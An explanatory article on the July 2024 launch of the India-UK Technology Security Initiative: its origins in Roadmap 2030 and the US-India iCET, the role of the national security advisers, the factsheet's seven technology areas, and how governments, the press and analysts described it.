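# The launch of the India-UK Technology Security Initiative in July 2024

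## How the initiative was prepared and announced, 2021 to July 2024

The Technology Security Initiative (TSI) is a framework under which India and the United Kingdom cooperate on seven technologies: telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced materials. The two countries' national security advisers coordinate it. David Lammy announced it in New Delhi on 24 July 2024, during his first visit to India as UK Foreign Secretary.

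A national security adviser (NSA) advises a prime minister on security and gets the ministries concerned to work together. Britain has had one only since 2010, and Thomas notes in *Jonathan Powell’s appointment as national security adviser* that career civil servants held the job until Powell's appointment in November 2024. Sir Tim Barrow was the British NSA through most of the events below. In his early 2023 evidence for the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *The work of the National Security Adviser* (2023), he called himself the secretary of the National Security Council, the group of senior ministers that the prime minister chairs, and said that he or a deputy led a weekly meeting of officials to prepare its business. Asked whether it was sensible to mix trade with security, he said he saw no tension. His Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, has a staff called the National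 Security Council Secretariat. NSAs are useful for technology deals because telecoms, mining and export licences each belong to a different ministry, and someone who works directly for the prime minister can press all of those ministries to act.

The governments use "critical and emerging technologies" to mean technologies that they think matter to both security and growth. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) described them as technologies that drive growth, make economies more competitive and protect national security. That description is broad, and the list of technologies varies somewhat between agreements.

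### The partnership of 2021

On 4 May 2021 the British and Indian prime ministers, Boris Johnson and Narendra Modi, held a summit by video link. They raised relations between their countries to a "Comprehensive Strategic Partnership", a diplomatic status that does not create an alliance. The UK government's accompanying *2030 Roadmap for India-UK future relations* (2021), or Roadmap 2030, was to guide cooperation for ten years.

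Technology is a small part of that plan, which also contains long lists of promises on trade, defence, migration, climate and culture. The two governments said they would set up working groups on telecoms and digital policy, which would feed into a new dialogue on technology between ministers. They would also share expertise on AI, including its regulation and ethics. The foreign ministers were to review the whole plan once a year. India and Britain had therefore already committed to discussing much of what later went into the TSI, and the main change after 2021 was who would lead those discussions.

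### The American model and a stop in London

The change came through India's work with the United States. President Joe Biden and Modi had announced a US-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022, and their NSAs, Jake Sullivan and Doval, held its first meeting on 31 January 2023. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), the heads of both countries' space agencies attended, along with science advisers and officials from defence, commerce and telecoms. The plans included common AI standards, chip supply chains, jet engines and astronaut training, and the two sides promised a standing mechanism to deal with regulatory barriers. Little of this work was public. A count published a few months later by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found four substantive official references to iCET.

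Doval went home by way of London. According to the news agency report *British PM Rishi Sunak joins UK India NSA meeting* (NewsDrum, 2023), he met Barrow at the Cabinet Office, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joined them for a while. The Indian High Commission called this a "special gesture" in a tweet on 4 February and said Sunak had promised his government's full support for closer ties in trade, defence, and science and technology. The report does not mention iCET.

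The link to iCET comes from *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* (2025), by Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi. They write that the British side told the Indian team it found the iCET structure attractive, that Sunak broke with protocol by dropping in, and that the TSI's administrative structure followed the American one "in some ways". This is one account, published more than two years after the meeting, and its wording suggests that it came from the Indian side.

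The UK government's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024) was very probably written with a 2023 White House text at hand. The White House introduced its list of fields with the words "To expand and deepen our technology partnership" and promised "new bilateral initiatives". The corresponding sentence in the factsheet opens with the same words, except that it has "technology security partnership", and contains the same promise.

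The two initiatives also have similar structures. NSAs lead both, their deputies check on progress between the main meetings, and both have a channel for resolving regulatory problems in technology trade. Sullivan and Doval held the second iCET meeting in Delhi on 17 June 2024, five weeks before Lammy's announcement. All seven of the TSI's technologies appear in the White House account of that meeting. The clearest difference in subject matter is that the Americans and Indians also had extensive programmes for space and defence production, which are not among the TSI's seven fields.

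### May 2024, and a change of government

By spring 2024 the British-Indian plan was called the "Technology and Security Initiative". Barrow and Doval discussed it on 9 May, during two days of talks in Delhi. NDTV's *Ajit Doval Discusses Critical Tech, Global Issues With UK Counterpart* (2024) quotes government officials who said it "will be a major bilateral mechanism". India TV reported that the two men worked on a roadmap for it. The official name had lost its "and" by July, but some writers, including those at Carnegie India, still use it. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that a fair amount of work on the TSI took place before its formal launch, in contrast to iCET.

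This work seems to have run mostly through the security advisers rather than the foreign ministries, at least in public. On 17 May the top civil servants of the two foreign ministries met in London to review Roadmap 2030. The UK government's *UK reaffirms 2030 Roadmap commitments at high level dialogue with India* covers their discussion of trade, defence, vaccines and student mobility but does not mention the new initiative, although Barrow and Doval had discussed it eight days earlier.

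All of this happened under Sunak's Conservative government. Labour won the British general election on 4 July 2024, taking 412 of 650 seats according to the *India-UK Bilateral Brief* from India's Ministry of External Affairs, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. Modi phoned to congratulate him on 6 July. Labour's manifesto had promised to seek "a new strategic partnership" with India, including a free trade agreement, so the nearly finished initiative suited it well. Lammy announced the TSI twenty days after the vote. That was too little time to negotiate a text on seven technologies from scratch, and talks had already taken place in May, so it is safe to treat the TSI as a Conservative-era project that Labour chose to complete.

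Barrow was still the British NSA on the day of the launch. In April Sunak had named General Gwyn Jenkins, the vice-chief of the defence staff, to succeed him that summer, but Starmer stopped the appointment, as Dunton (2024) reported on 27 August in *PM 'halts appointment' of next national security adviser*. Arab News' *UK PM blocks general from national security role*, on the same decision, calls Barrow the "incumbent". Starmer eventually chose Jonathan Powell, once Tony Blair's chief of staff, and on 8 November Markson (2024) still wrote in *Starmer appoints Jonathan Powell as national security adviser* that Powell "will replace" Barrow. Doval and Barrow were therefore both in post from the London meeting of February 2023 to the announcement in Delhi, even though the British government changed in between.

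### Lammy in Delhi, 24 and 25 July

Lammy landed in Delhi on the morning of Wednesday 24 July, according to Lokmat Times' *Looking forward to our conversation* (2024), and met S. Jaishankar, India's External Affairs Minister, that day. He also called on Modi and had separate talks with Doval. The two governments announced the TSI after the meeting with Jaishankar, and Modi welcomed it in a post on X the same day. According to ThePrint's *India, UK unveil futuristic Technology Security Initiative to further broadbase strategic collaboration*, the Indian side raised the activities in Britain of supporters of a separate Sikh state, Khalistan, and the British side raised the case of Christian Michel, a British national in an Indian jail.

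Lammy went on from Delhi to Laos for a meeting of Southeast Asian foreign ministers. The Wire reported that he came to India from Laos, but the UK government's *Foreign Secretary travels to India to cement stronger partnership*, issued before the trip, puts Laos after India.

The copy of the factsheet on the British government's website is dated 25 July, but India's Ministry of External Affairs (MEA) was already giving out the text on 24 July, and ThePrint quoted its opening sentence that day.

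The TSI was the main item in a wider package. The other items in the UK government's press release for the visit, *Foreign Secretary meets Indian Prime Minister Modi*, are mostly about climate: joint work on offshore wind and green hydrogen, and money for clean growth, forests, and climate-resilient cities. MEA's release put more weight on security. According to Businessworld's account of it, the ministers agreed to deepen defence cooperation in the Indo-Pacific and to consider renewing Roadmap 2030, a ten-year plan then three years old, with higher ambitions.

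The only sum in the British release was £7 million for research on future telecoms. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public research funder, was to share the cost with India's Department of Science and Technology. UKRI's *£7 million UK-India telecoms research collaboration announced* (2024) describes a programme of three to four projects over four years, on subjects such as cybersecurity and open radio access networks, which let equipment from different makers work together. The programme builds on an earlier British-funded scheme, the UKRI-India Future Networks Initiative.

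The British release described this as a "new" funding call, but it had opened to Indian applicants on 16 July, eight days before Lammy announced it, according to UKRI's *India-UK joint opportunity in telecommunications research*. The British side put in £3.5 million and India promised to match it. UKTIN's *India-UK joint opportunity in telecommunications research* (2024), a notice from the British telecoms innovation network, is dated 19 July and gives an award range of £800,000 to £1.06 million. In the factsheet, the two governments promised to launch a joint research programme on future telecoms in 2024, funded by UKRI and the same Indian department. This is almost certainly the same programme, which would mean that one of the TSI's promises was already being carried out when the initiative was announced.

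### The trade deal in the background

The larger economic goal, a free trade agreement, was not ready. India and Britain had been negotiating one since January 2022, and Johnson had wanted it finished by Diwali that October. ABC News' *India and UK launch tech initiative* reports that 13 rounds of talks brought no breakthrough before the two sides suspended them for their 2024 general elections.

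Some talks continued during that pause. In *New Strategic Partnership Between India and UK* (2024), an answer to a member of parliament from India's Ministry of External Affairs, a junior minister said that Indian negotiators had visited Britain from 16 to 19 April and that a team on trade in services had gone from 8 to 10 May. The second trip overlapped for a couple of days with Barrow's technology talks in Delhi. In July both governments praised the "substantial progress" of the trade talks and hoped to conclude them soon. Lammy refused to set a target date because, he said, the previous government had repeatedly set and missed them.

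### Who agreed the initiative, and when

The NSAs settled the terms of the TSI, the prime ministers put their authority behind it, and Lammy announced it while he was in Delhi. Accounts of the launch are compatible with this but emphasise different people. The UK government said in its press release that the NSAs had "spearheaded and agreed" the TSI after negotiations between the two countries, and that Lammy delivered it on behalf of the prime minister. The MEA used nearly the same wording. In the factsheet, however, the two governments wrote that the prime ministers "are launching" it, and the news agency IANS reported on 24 July, in *India, UK launch joint Technology Security Initiative spanning 7 key areas*, that the prime ministers had launched it.

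techUK's *The UK and India sign a new Technology Security Initiative* (2024), a later description from the British technology industry's trade association, goes further and says that the prime ministers signed the initiative. Digital Policy Alert's later database entry, *Adopted UK-India Technology Security Initiative*, says that they "adopted" it on 25 July, the date on the British copy of the factsheet.

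The two governments probably did not sign the TSI. Neither the press release nor the factsheet mentions a signing, and the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' list of contacts between Modi and Starmer shows no in-person meeting until the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November 2024. The ministry's *Overview of Major Achievements during the Month of July 2024* (2024) includes an agreement with Mozambique on drug standards but not the TSI. This omission is weaker evidence because the overview also leaves out Lammy's visit.

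The date of the NSAs' agreement is harder to establish, since neither government gave one in its July announcement. It most likely came between 9 May, when Barrow and Doval met, and 24 July. The two may well have settled much of the substance at their meeting, but the officials who spoke to reporters that day used the future tense and described a discussion. Starmer's ministers inherited a finished text if the agreement came before the election, but had at least a short chance to change it if it came after.

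## What the July 2024 factsheet set out: aims, security advisers and seven technologies

The factsheet is the founding text of the TSI. The copy on the UK government's website opens with a short section on aims and arrangements, followed by seven lists of projects. The UK and Indian versions appear to have the same content, judging by IANS's 24 July summary of the Indian copy.

The two governments aimed to raise their strategic partnership "to the next level" by reinforcing their existing work on technology, widening the mandates of current talks and adding new ones.

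A more specific aim was to build "technology value chain partnerships". A value chain is the series of steps from raw materials and design to a finished product, and presumably each country would take the steps it does well. Chaudhuri and colleagues described Britain as strong in research but weak at large-scale manufacturing, and India as roughly the reverse. This fits vaccines better than chips, where both countries are strong in design. techUK's *Securing the Future* (2025), a paper written with the Confederation of Indian Industry, put design at 67% of Britain's semiconductor industry and India's share of the world's chip designers at 20%.

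An Indian science minister later told parliament more plainly what India wants from such agreements. In Rajya Sabha's *Strategic Technology Partnerships* (2025), an answer to a member of the upper house, the minister listed the TSI among India's technology partnerships and said these should bring better access to technology, fewer regulatory restrictions and easier movement of skilled people, with the goal of joint development and production. The factsheet has a good deal on research exchanges but nothing on visas.

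The governments did not define "technology security". In the project lists, "security" mostly refers to telecoms networks and computer hardware. The lists also put a lot of emphasis on making supply chains more resilient. The only military item is a possible centre in India that would recycle critical minerals and might also handle "advanced military waste".

### Who does what

The NSAs coordinate the initiative, set its priority areas and "identify interdependencies", which probably means finding where one technology or one country's industry relies on another. For example, telecoms equipment needs chips, and chips need minerals. Their deputies review progress every six months, so the first review was due around January 2025. The governments did not say how often the NSAs would meet, or whether anyone outside government would see the results of the reviews.

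Below the deputies, named ministries carry out the work in each field. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for six of the seven fields. India divides the seven among five ministries and departments, so it has more to coordinate.

The Strategic Tech Dialogue covers telecoms, semiconductors and AI, and the governments promised to expand its mandate. Roadmap 2030 had called for such talks in 2021, and the two countries announced them during Johnson's trip to India in April 2022. narendramodi.in's *Visit of the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom to India* describes a "Ministerial-level dialogue" on technologies such as 5G and AI. So under the TSI, security advisers set priorities for talks that ministers lead. The factsheet has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two groups.

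There are also two channels outside this hierarchy. One is for companies and universities to "help shape the TSI", though the factsheet does not specify how. The other is for trade in critical and emerging technologies, including problems with licences and regulations. The MEA leads this second channel for India, while the British lead is listed only as "the UK government", without a department.

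### What the security advisers could change

Chaudhuri and colleagues thought that monitoring by the NSAs could reduce friction inside each government. Export licensing is probably the best example. Many of the TSI's technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and a company may need a licence to send them abroad. According to the Rajya Sabha answer, India's commerce ministry or defence ministry issues these licences after checking who will use the goods and whether the export fits the country's security and foreign policy. The MEA was to lead a channel about licences that other ministries grant, so it would need help from someone with authority over all of them.

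Britain had already simplified part of its own export licensing system. In June 2022 it published two open general export licences for India. The UK government's notice to exporters, *NTE 2022/19* (2022), says they cover a range of dual-use and military equipment. A company that registers for such a licence and keeps to its conditions does not have to apply for each sale.

techUK complained in 2025 that the range of products was too narrow. Exporters of other controlled goods had to apply case by case, and the licensing unit aimed to decide within 60 days, while American and Japanese competitors had no such wait. techUK represents companies that want lighter controls, so its account of the burden is not neutral. But it also pointed to a real difference in the rules: the United States gives India the same licensing benefits as its closest allies, and Britain leaves India off the list of low-risk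 destinations for its broadest export authorisation.

British academics told Chaudhuri and colleagues that the rules made joint research with India "extremely onerous". A company can usually say what its product is for, but researchers may be unable to get a licence in advance because their technology is unfinished and its eventual use is unclear. This matters for the TSI because many of its projects are between universities. The factsheet also includes a promise to open laboratories and prototyping facilities in Manchester, Cambridge and Bengaluru to each other's researchers.

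An NSA can weigh such cases as part of a general judgment about how far to trust India with sensitive technology, whereas a licensing official mostly has to look at one application at a time. This might not lead to more approvals, since security officials also have reasons to be cautious. The factsheet contains no promise to relax any particular control. Under iCET, India and the United States had a Strategic Trade Dialogue for these questions, led by the Indian foreign secretary and American undersecretaries, and Chaudhuri and colleagues recommended the same for the TSI. The trade channel in the factsheet has a similar purpose, but no timetable or level of seniority is specified for it.

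The NSAs also got no budget, no joint staff and no power to issue licences, so the money and approvals would still have to come from the ministries. Chaudhuri and colleagues also could not find a clear strategic reason for the initiative and worried that it might become another scientific exchange programme. The factsheet gives some support to this criticism, because its stated reason for the TSI, the growing role of technology in security and economic development, would apply to almost any two countries.

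### The seven technologies

The table gives the main commitments in each field. Open RAN, in the first row, is short for open radio access network.

| Technology | Main commitments | Responsible in India | Responsible in the UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telecoms | A partnership between Britain's SONIC Labs and India's Centre for Development of Telematics, partly on Open RAN; a joint research programme in 2024 | Department of Telecoms | DSIT |
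| Critical minerals | An observatory to share data on supply chains; pilot projects | Ministry of Mines | FCDO; Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
| Semiconductors | A search for joint research in chip design and packaging, and for trade missions | Ministry of Electronics and IT | DSIT |
| AI | Joint work on bias in AI systems; an expert report on areas for cooperation | Ministry of Electronics and IT | DSIT |
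| Quantum | A high-level dialogue on national strategies; joint hackathons | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT |
| Biotechnology and health-tech | A partnership on engineering biology; cooperation on technology for women's health | Department of Biotechnology | DSIT |
| Advanced materials | A high-level dialogue; links between graphene laboratories | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT |

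The plans for critical minerals are among the most concrete. The University of Cambridge and two Indian institutes, IIT (ISM) Dhanbad and IIT Bombay, were to lead the observatory. The two countries' geological surveys were to work on three-dimensional models and on better ways of finding rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Other institutes would study how to recover minerals from discarded products. The factsheet also includes an item on offshore mining.

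The semiconductor plans are much looser. All five items follow the words "will seek opportunities for", so the governments promised to look for joint research and closer supply chains but did not commit to any. Their examples of important uses for chips were clean energy, advanced telecoms and cybersecurity. They did not include AI, which is surprising because demand for AI chips was already very high in 2024.

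The factsheet's quantum section calls the technology "an important area for discussion", and most of the plans it lists are for discussion. The hackathons were to cover problems in the car industry, life sciences, chemicals and greenhouse gases. The section does not mention encryption, although the threat quantum computers pose to current encryption is one of the main reasons security officials care about them.

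Some of the named institutions soon publicised their roles. On 1 August the University of Manchester's *National Graphene Institute to play key role in UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2024) called the institute a "key stakeholder". The factsheet names it, along with a Cambridge centre and one in Bengaluru, for work on materials about an atom thick. But the research was still at the "scoping" stage, in which the laboratories would work out what they might do together.

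techUK objected in 2025 that the TSI's research commitments were directed only at creating intellectual property, and wanted more emphasis on products. This is somewhat unfair to the text, which also contains telecoms pilot projects, joint business ventures in chips and a plan to bring new materials closer to commercial use. It is fairer as a complaint about what had money behind it: techUK noted that the £7 million for telecoms research was aimed more at universities than at companies.

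### Artificial intelligence

The AI part opens with a commitment to work towards "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI". The governments also wanted more "interoperability between our AI governance frameworks". This usually means that a company that has tested and documented a system for one country can reuse much of that work in the other, even if the two countries' rules differ. No project in the list deals with this directly, and the governments did not say which rules or standards they would compare first.

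The two governments promised to work together more closely in the G20, the United Nations and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body on responsible AI that India chaired in 2024. They also welcomed the results of Britain's AI Safety Summit and India's GPAI summit, both held in late 2023. The British summit was largely about dangers from the most advanced models. GPAI has a wider agenda, and the practical projects in the factsheet are much closer to it.

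The most developed of these projects is on bias, meaning systematic errors that put some groups of people at a disadvantage. The governments planned joint "bias detection challenges", presumably competitions to find such errors, along with a joint conference and a platform where the two sides could develop and test remedies. The aim was to give researchers, policymakers and people in industry the skills to find and reduce bias. The factsheet gives no organiser or date for any of this. techUK's summary from that summer mentions "funding" for the challenges, but the governments did not promise any in the factsheet.

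The joint Centre for Responsible AI was an aim rather than a firm commitment. IIT Madras, the Indian Institute of Science and the universities of Southampton and Oxford were already completing some work together. The governments said they would build on it to produce recommendations, which would provide "building blocks" for a centre of British and Indian experts. They set no date for a decision to create the centre or for its opening. techUK's description of an aim to "eventually create" one is about right.

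The governments would commission a report from a group of experts recommending specific areas for joint work on AI and its uses. In the same item, they promised more cooperation between Indian institutions and British AI centres such as the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The remaining items include trade missions, a "mechanism" for exchanging policy on uses of AI, and support for research partnerships alongside existing programmes on weather and education. The governments would also look for ways to share knowledge about machine learning models and data governance.

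The factsheet includes no plan to test advanced AI models together or to share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It also does not mention AI safety institutes. Britain had set one up around the time of its summit, but India had no equivalent in July 2024, which may explain the omission. The two governments' priorities have since moved closer to this subject. In December 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named AI security as a main area for work with India, according to Webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026).

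The factsheet covers standards separately, in its opening part. The two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on global technology governance, where they would try to coordinate their positions on digital technical standards, the specifications that let products from different makers work together. A country whose companies help write these standards can gain a commercial advantage. The governments also supported the "multi-stakeholder" model of internet governance, which gives companies, engineers and civil society a say alongside governments. They also hoped to promote web addresses in more languages and scripts.

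Nachiappan and Tanwar (2024), in *Exploring New Frontiers*, saw the TSI as putting more weight than iCET on standards in general and on rules for the internet. This is a difference of degree, since the US and India had also planned to work on common AI standards.

### Which promises could be checked

The factsheet's verbs are a useful first guide to how firm its promises are. If a government says it will "launch", "establish" or "set up" something, outsiders can later check whether it exists. If it says it will "explore", "encourage", "facilitate" or "promote" something, it commits only to an effort, and even one meeting might count. Of the 36 bullet points in the seven project lists, only four open with "launch" or "establish". Two are on telecoms, one is on recycling minerals and one is on the AI policy mechanism. A few other firm verbs appear elsewhere in the lists or in the sentences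 that introduce them, including those for the minerals observatory and the engineering biology partnership.

But the strength of a commitment depends as much on what the governments promised to create as on the verb. They promised to "establish a mechanism" for AI policy, which sounds firm, but a regular phone call between officials could satisfy it. The high-level dialogues on quantum technology and advanced materials have the same weakness. The wording on the bias challenges is softer, since the governments promised only to "equip" people with skills, but anyone could check whether a challenge took place.

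On this basis, the best tests of the TSI are the minerals observatory, the partnership between SONIC Labs and its Indian counterpart, the bias challenges and conference, and the AI expert report. The half-yearly reviews are also a fair test because they have a schedule. Neither the Centre for Responsible AI nor the minerals recycling centre would be a broken promise if it never opened. The governments said only that they would "explore" the recycling centre.

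Apart from the reviews, the factsheet gives a date for only one new project, the telecoms research programme, which is due in 2024. The governments also promised that India's 2024 chairmanship of GPAI would deliver "successful outcomes", but did not say what would count as success.

The factsheet has no spending figures either, and the £7 million for telecoms research appears only in the UK government's press release. Larger amounts came later, such as the initial £24 million in joint funding for a telecoms centre that Narayan described to MPs in Parallel Parliament's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative Debate* (2026).

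## How officials, the press and analysts described it in summer 2024

Ministers and reporters mostly described the TSI as a source of economic growth or a step forward in India-UK relations, and said little about the individual projects in the factsheet. Analysts paid more attention to its purpose, and two argued that China was the real reason for it.

### The British and Indian governments

The UK government put telecoms security and investment at the top of its 24 July press release, ahead of economic growth and climate. It called the announcement part of a "reset with the Global South", a loose term for the developing and emerging countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Lammy said in the release that the new government would "put growth at the heart of our foreign policy" and that the TSI would bring "innovation, jobs and investment". Peter Kyle, the minister in charge of DSIT, expected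 "growth and untold benefits for citizens across both nations".

The two ministers said little about security. Lammy used the word twice, once in the initiative's name and once in a general phrase about "our security and prosperity at home", and Kyle did not use it. Lammy again promised investment and jobs in a post on X, reported in Lokmat Times' *Fantastic to be in Delhi as we announce UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2024).

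The emphasis on growth and jobs probably came from the priorities of the new Labour government, which had inherited the project, rather than from the negotiations. The UK government's factsheet does not contain the words "growth" or "jobs", and gives the role of technology in "national security and economic development" as the reason for the TSI. Before Lammy travelled, however, the government had put growth "at the top of the agenda" for his visit.

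The Indian statements were shorter and more diplomatic, and neither Modi nor Jaishankar made any claim about jobs or growth. In his post on X, given in full in PM India's *Appreciate priority accorded by UK PM to deepen ties with India* (2024), Modi greeted Lammy and expressed appreciation for the priority Starmer had given to the partnership, then welcomed the TSI and "the desire to conclude a mutually beneficial FTA" in a single sentence. The official account of their meeting, narendramodi.in's *FS David Lammy expresses UK's desire to realize full potential*, records that Modi welcomed the "understanding reached" to launch the initiative. Jaishankar wrote that it would "open new avenues for collaboration".

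According to ThePrint's *Jaishankar, UK Foreign Secy Lammy agree to boost cooperation*, a news agency report, the MEA's press release covered defence in the Indo-Pacific, threats from non-state actors, migration, the trade agreement and the new channel for resolving licensing problems. None of these is in the British release of 24 July, which mentions trade only in general terms. The licensing channel is the most significant omission, because easier access to controlled technology was one of the main things India wanted from such partnerships. British ministers had less reason to publicise it to voters.

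The MEA also recommended the factsheet to companies and universities as "precise guidance", although it had few dates and no budget. The recommendation suggests that the ministry expected people outside government to do much of the work.

The British presented India as one part of a wider change in policy towards the Global South. Jaishankar did not use the phrase "Global South" in his opening remarks or his post. He spoke of two countries that both had "a big global presence" and should work together on global issues. The difference was only in tone, and both governments described the TSI itself in nearly the same words.

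### What the newspapers led with

Many news reports closely followed the press releases, so their emphasis depended a good deal on which government's release the reporter had used. The Reuters story, written in London and reprinted in China Daily as *UK and India launch technology security initiative* (2024), led with economic growth, telecoms security and investment, all three from the opening lines of the British release.

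The news agency Press Trust of India published separate stories from London and Delhi on the same day. The London story, which The Week ran as *David Lammy launches UK-India Tech Security Initiative*, almost entirely summarised the British release. The Delhi story, which ThePrint carried, called the TSI a "mega" initiative and led with the aim of raising the strategic partnership to a higher level. It quoted the MEA's text first and the British one much further down.

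The Associated Press led with growth and Lammy's first official visit. The version on ABC News describes one of his priorities as "a reset with Europe, both on climate and with the Global South", which makes little sense. The Diplomat ran the same report but shortened this to a reset with the Global South, including India.

Bloomberg (2024) based its report on the Indian statement and gave the security advisers more prominence, saying in the second sentence that they would lead the initiative. It also linked the plans for chips to India's drive to build semiconductor factories, a link most of the other reports left out.

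The Jersey Evening Post's *Lammy hails new India-UK deal aimed at deepening ties*, a story from the British news agency PA, singles out AI in its opening sentence and names the other six technologies only further down. It does not explain what the two countries would do about AI. An editor may have picked AI because it was the technology readers were most likely to recognise.

The Wire, an Indian news site, focused more on politics. Its opening paragraph reports the launch and then Lammy's refusal to set a deadline for the trade deal. Much of the rest covers Labour's difficult history with India, including a 2019 party resolution supporting self-determination in Kashmir and a letter on Kashmir that Lammy and other MPs sent to the UN Secretary-General. Indian interviewers asked him about Sikh separatists and prejudice against Hindus. When asked about the prejudice, he mentioned a great-great-grandmother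 who left Calcutta for Guyana as an indentured worker. For these readers, the TSI was a fairly small part of a visit meant to repair relations.

### Some recurring mistakes

The most common error was to report that the TSI had been signed, as techUK did. New India Abroad's *UK-India announce Technology Security Initiative* also states that the two countries "signed" it on 24 July. Computing's *UK and India announce joint Technology Security Initiative* said more vaguely that Lammy had "formalised the agreement" with Modi and Jaishankar.

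The British government's release probably added to the confusion over whether the TSI had been signed, because it called the TSI a "first of its kind agreement" and readers tend to assume that agreements are signed. "First of its kind" may have been true for Britain, but India already had a similar initiative with the United States, called iCET.

Some reporters got the list of technologies wrong. Bloomberg wrote "advanced minerals" instead of advanced materials, and PTI's Delhi story included clean energy, which was part of the wider package Lammy announced but is not one of the TSI's seven fields. Computing reported that the two countries would "establish interoperable AI governance frameworks", but the aim in the factsheet was only to strengthen interoperability between their existing frameworks.

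Total Telecom's *New UK govt boosts tech security ties with India* complained that the practical form of the work was "left ambiguous", and added that this was typical of cybersecurity partnerships. This was a fair criticism of the press release but less so of the factsheet, where the telecoms plans name the laboratories and subjects involved. The TSI also covers much more than cybersecurity, which comes up mainly as one possible use for chips.

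### Comparisons with iCET

Specialists in Asia quickly recognised that the TSI followed an American model. Seshadri (2024), in *Economic Security and Resilience Review*, called it "structurally" a "mirror image" of the US-India iCET. Seshadri, a retired Indian diplomat at the Delhi Policy Group think tank, reviews events each month for their effect on India's economic security. He picked out two results of Lammy's visit, the TSI and the renewed commitment to a trade agreement, and covered both in about a page.

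Nachiappan and Tanwar compared the TSI with iCET more fully in a brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore on 1 August. They agreed that the leadership and most of the subjects were the same. Apart from the greater weight on internet standards, the main difference they found was that the TSI had no clear equivalent to iCET's plans for producing defence equipment such as drones, artillery and missiles.

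The factsheet supports them on this, since its only military reference is about recycling waste. But the MEA's release shows that Britain and India were discussing defence elsewhere, so the lack of a defence section in the TSI does not mean they had no interest in the subject. "Mirror image" therefore fits the way the two initiatives were run, but it describes their contents poorly.

Nachiappan and Tanwar called the TSI a "take-off point" and thought any benefits would build up slowly. They saw possible early gains in British help for India's AI plans, British investment in Indian chip-making, and new choices of equipment for 5G and 6G networks.

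### Was it about China?

India had similar technology partnerships with the United States, with the European Union, and through the Quad (India, the US, Japan and Australia). Nachiappan and Tanwar wrote that China was the "intended and implicit reason" for all of them. In one version of their argument, the US and its partners were working together to limit the growth of China's technology industry and to curb its harmful activities online. In the other, countries that depended heavily on China or Taiwan for goods such as chips wanted to protect themselves in case a crisis between the two cut off supplies.

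The factsheet does not mention China or any other country outside the partnership. This proves little either way, since governments often avoid naming the rival they have in mind, and the word "implicit" is consistent with that. A better test is whether the projects would make sense as a response to China.

Several of the planned areas of cooperation fit the description of the initiative as insurance well. The two governments planned to work on "telecoms diversification" and Open RAN, both of which are meant to give buyers more suppliers to choose from. Britain needed alternatives because it had decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks. The work on rare earths fits too. Seshadri's July review summarises the Indian government's latest *Economic Survey*, published two days before Lammy arrived, in which officials worried about China's near monopoly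 in producing and processing critical minerals.

The evidence that the TSI was meant to hold China back is much weaker. The factsheet contains no joint export restrictions, no screening of Chinese investment and no ban on Chinese suppliers. Many of its projects, such as those on women's health and on cement and glass, have no obvious connection to China.

India's policy on Chinese investment was also unsettled that month. The *Economic Survey* argued that India could not build up its manufacturing without joining Chinese supply chains, and that it had to choose between relying only on imports and accepting some Chinese investment as well. On 30 July the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that the government was not rethinking its position on Chinese investment and that the survey's ideas did not bind it. The debate showed that the government wanted to depend less on China, which is a more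 modest aim than limiting China's technology industry.

Nachiappan and Tanwar also cited no statement by a British or Indian official about China's part in the TSI. Chaudhuri and colleagues, who spoke to officials in both capitals, still could not find a clear strategic rationale in 2025, which would be odd if the two governments had agreed on one as simple as concern about China. Concern about Chinese supplies very likely influenced the choice of projects in telecoms and minerals, but it is too simple an explanation for the whole initiative.

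### The trade deal and the view from business

Chatham House, a London think tank, published *The UK needs an India strategy that goes beyond the trade deal* (2024) on the day of the launch, but did not name the TSI in it. It mentioned a "bulwark against China" only near the end, as one of several reasons India mattered to Britain. It mainly argued that British governments had concentrated too much on the trade agreement, which by official estimates would add about 0.22% to Britain's GDP by 2035. It called for more progress on technology, defence, education and energy, and for practical steps on visas, such as quotas for nurses or IT workers.

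Chatham House also thought that Britain had become a lower priority for India. It pointed out that only 3% of India's arms purchases over the previous decade had come from Britain, while France had become India's second-largest supplier after Russia. It also said that no British prime minister had visited India since 2016, but Boris Johnson went in 2022.

The TSI addressed part of this criticism on the day it appeared by giving the two countries a technology plan that did not depend on the trade talks. It did nothing about visas and almost nothing about defence, which were harder subjects for both governments.

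Companies seem to have cared more about the trade deal, at least at first. *UK India Business Council sees the UK Foreign Secretary David Lammy's India* (Nagpal and McCallum, 2024), the business group's response to the visit, mentions the TSI in passing. McCallum, the council's chief executive, said its members wanted a quick end to the trade negotiations. A trade agreement would change tariffs and rules for many firms at once, whereas the TSI offered most of them only a chance to take part in later projects.

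techUK's members work in the industries concerned, and it took more interest. On 30 July it went through the seven fields one by one, picking out the trade missions, research partnerships and promised talks on regulation that companies might be able to join. It called the TSI "a significant step forward" but evidently thought that the plans needed more work, because it promised a white paper on how to put some of them into practice. It did not yet raise the complaints about export licences and research funding that it would make in 2025.

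### AI risk

Almost nobody presented the TSI as a measure against the risks of AI. Lammy came closest among the ministers when he spoke of "the challenges of the future from AI to critical minerals", but his next sentence was about growth and jobs. Kyle listed AI among the technologies that would "unlock countless new opportunities". The Indian statements mentioned AI as one item in a list.

The British government had hosted the AI Safety Summit less than nine months earlier, but neither Lammy nor Kyle mentioned it in the release.

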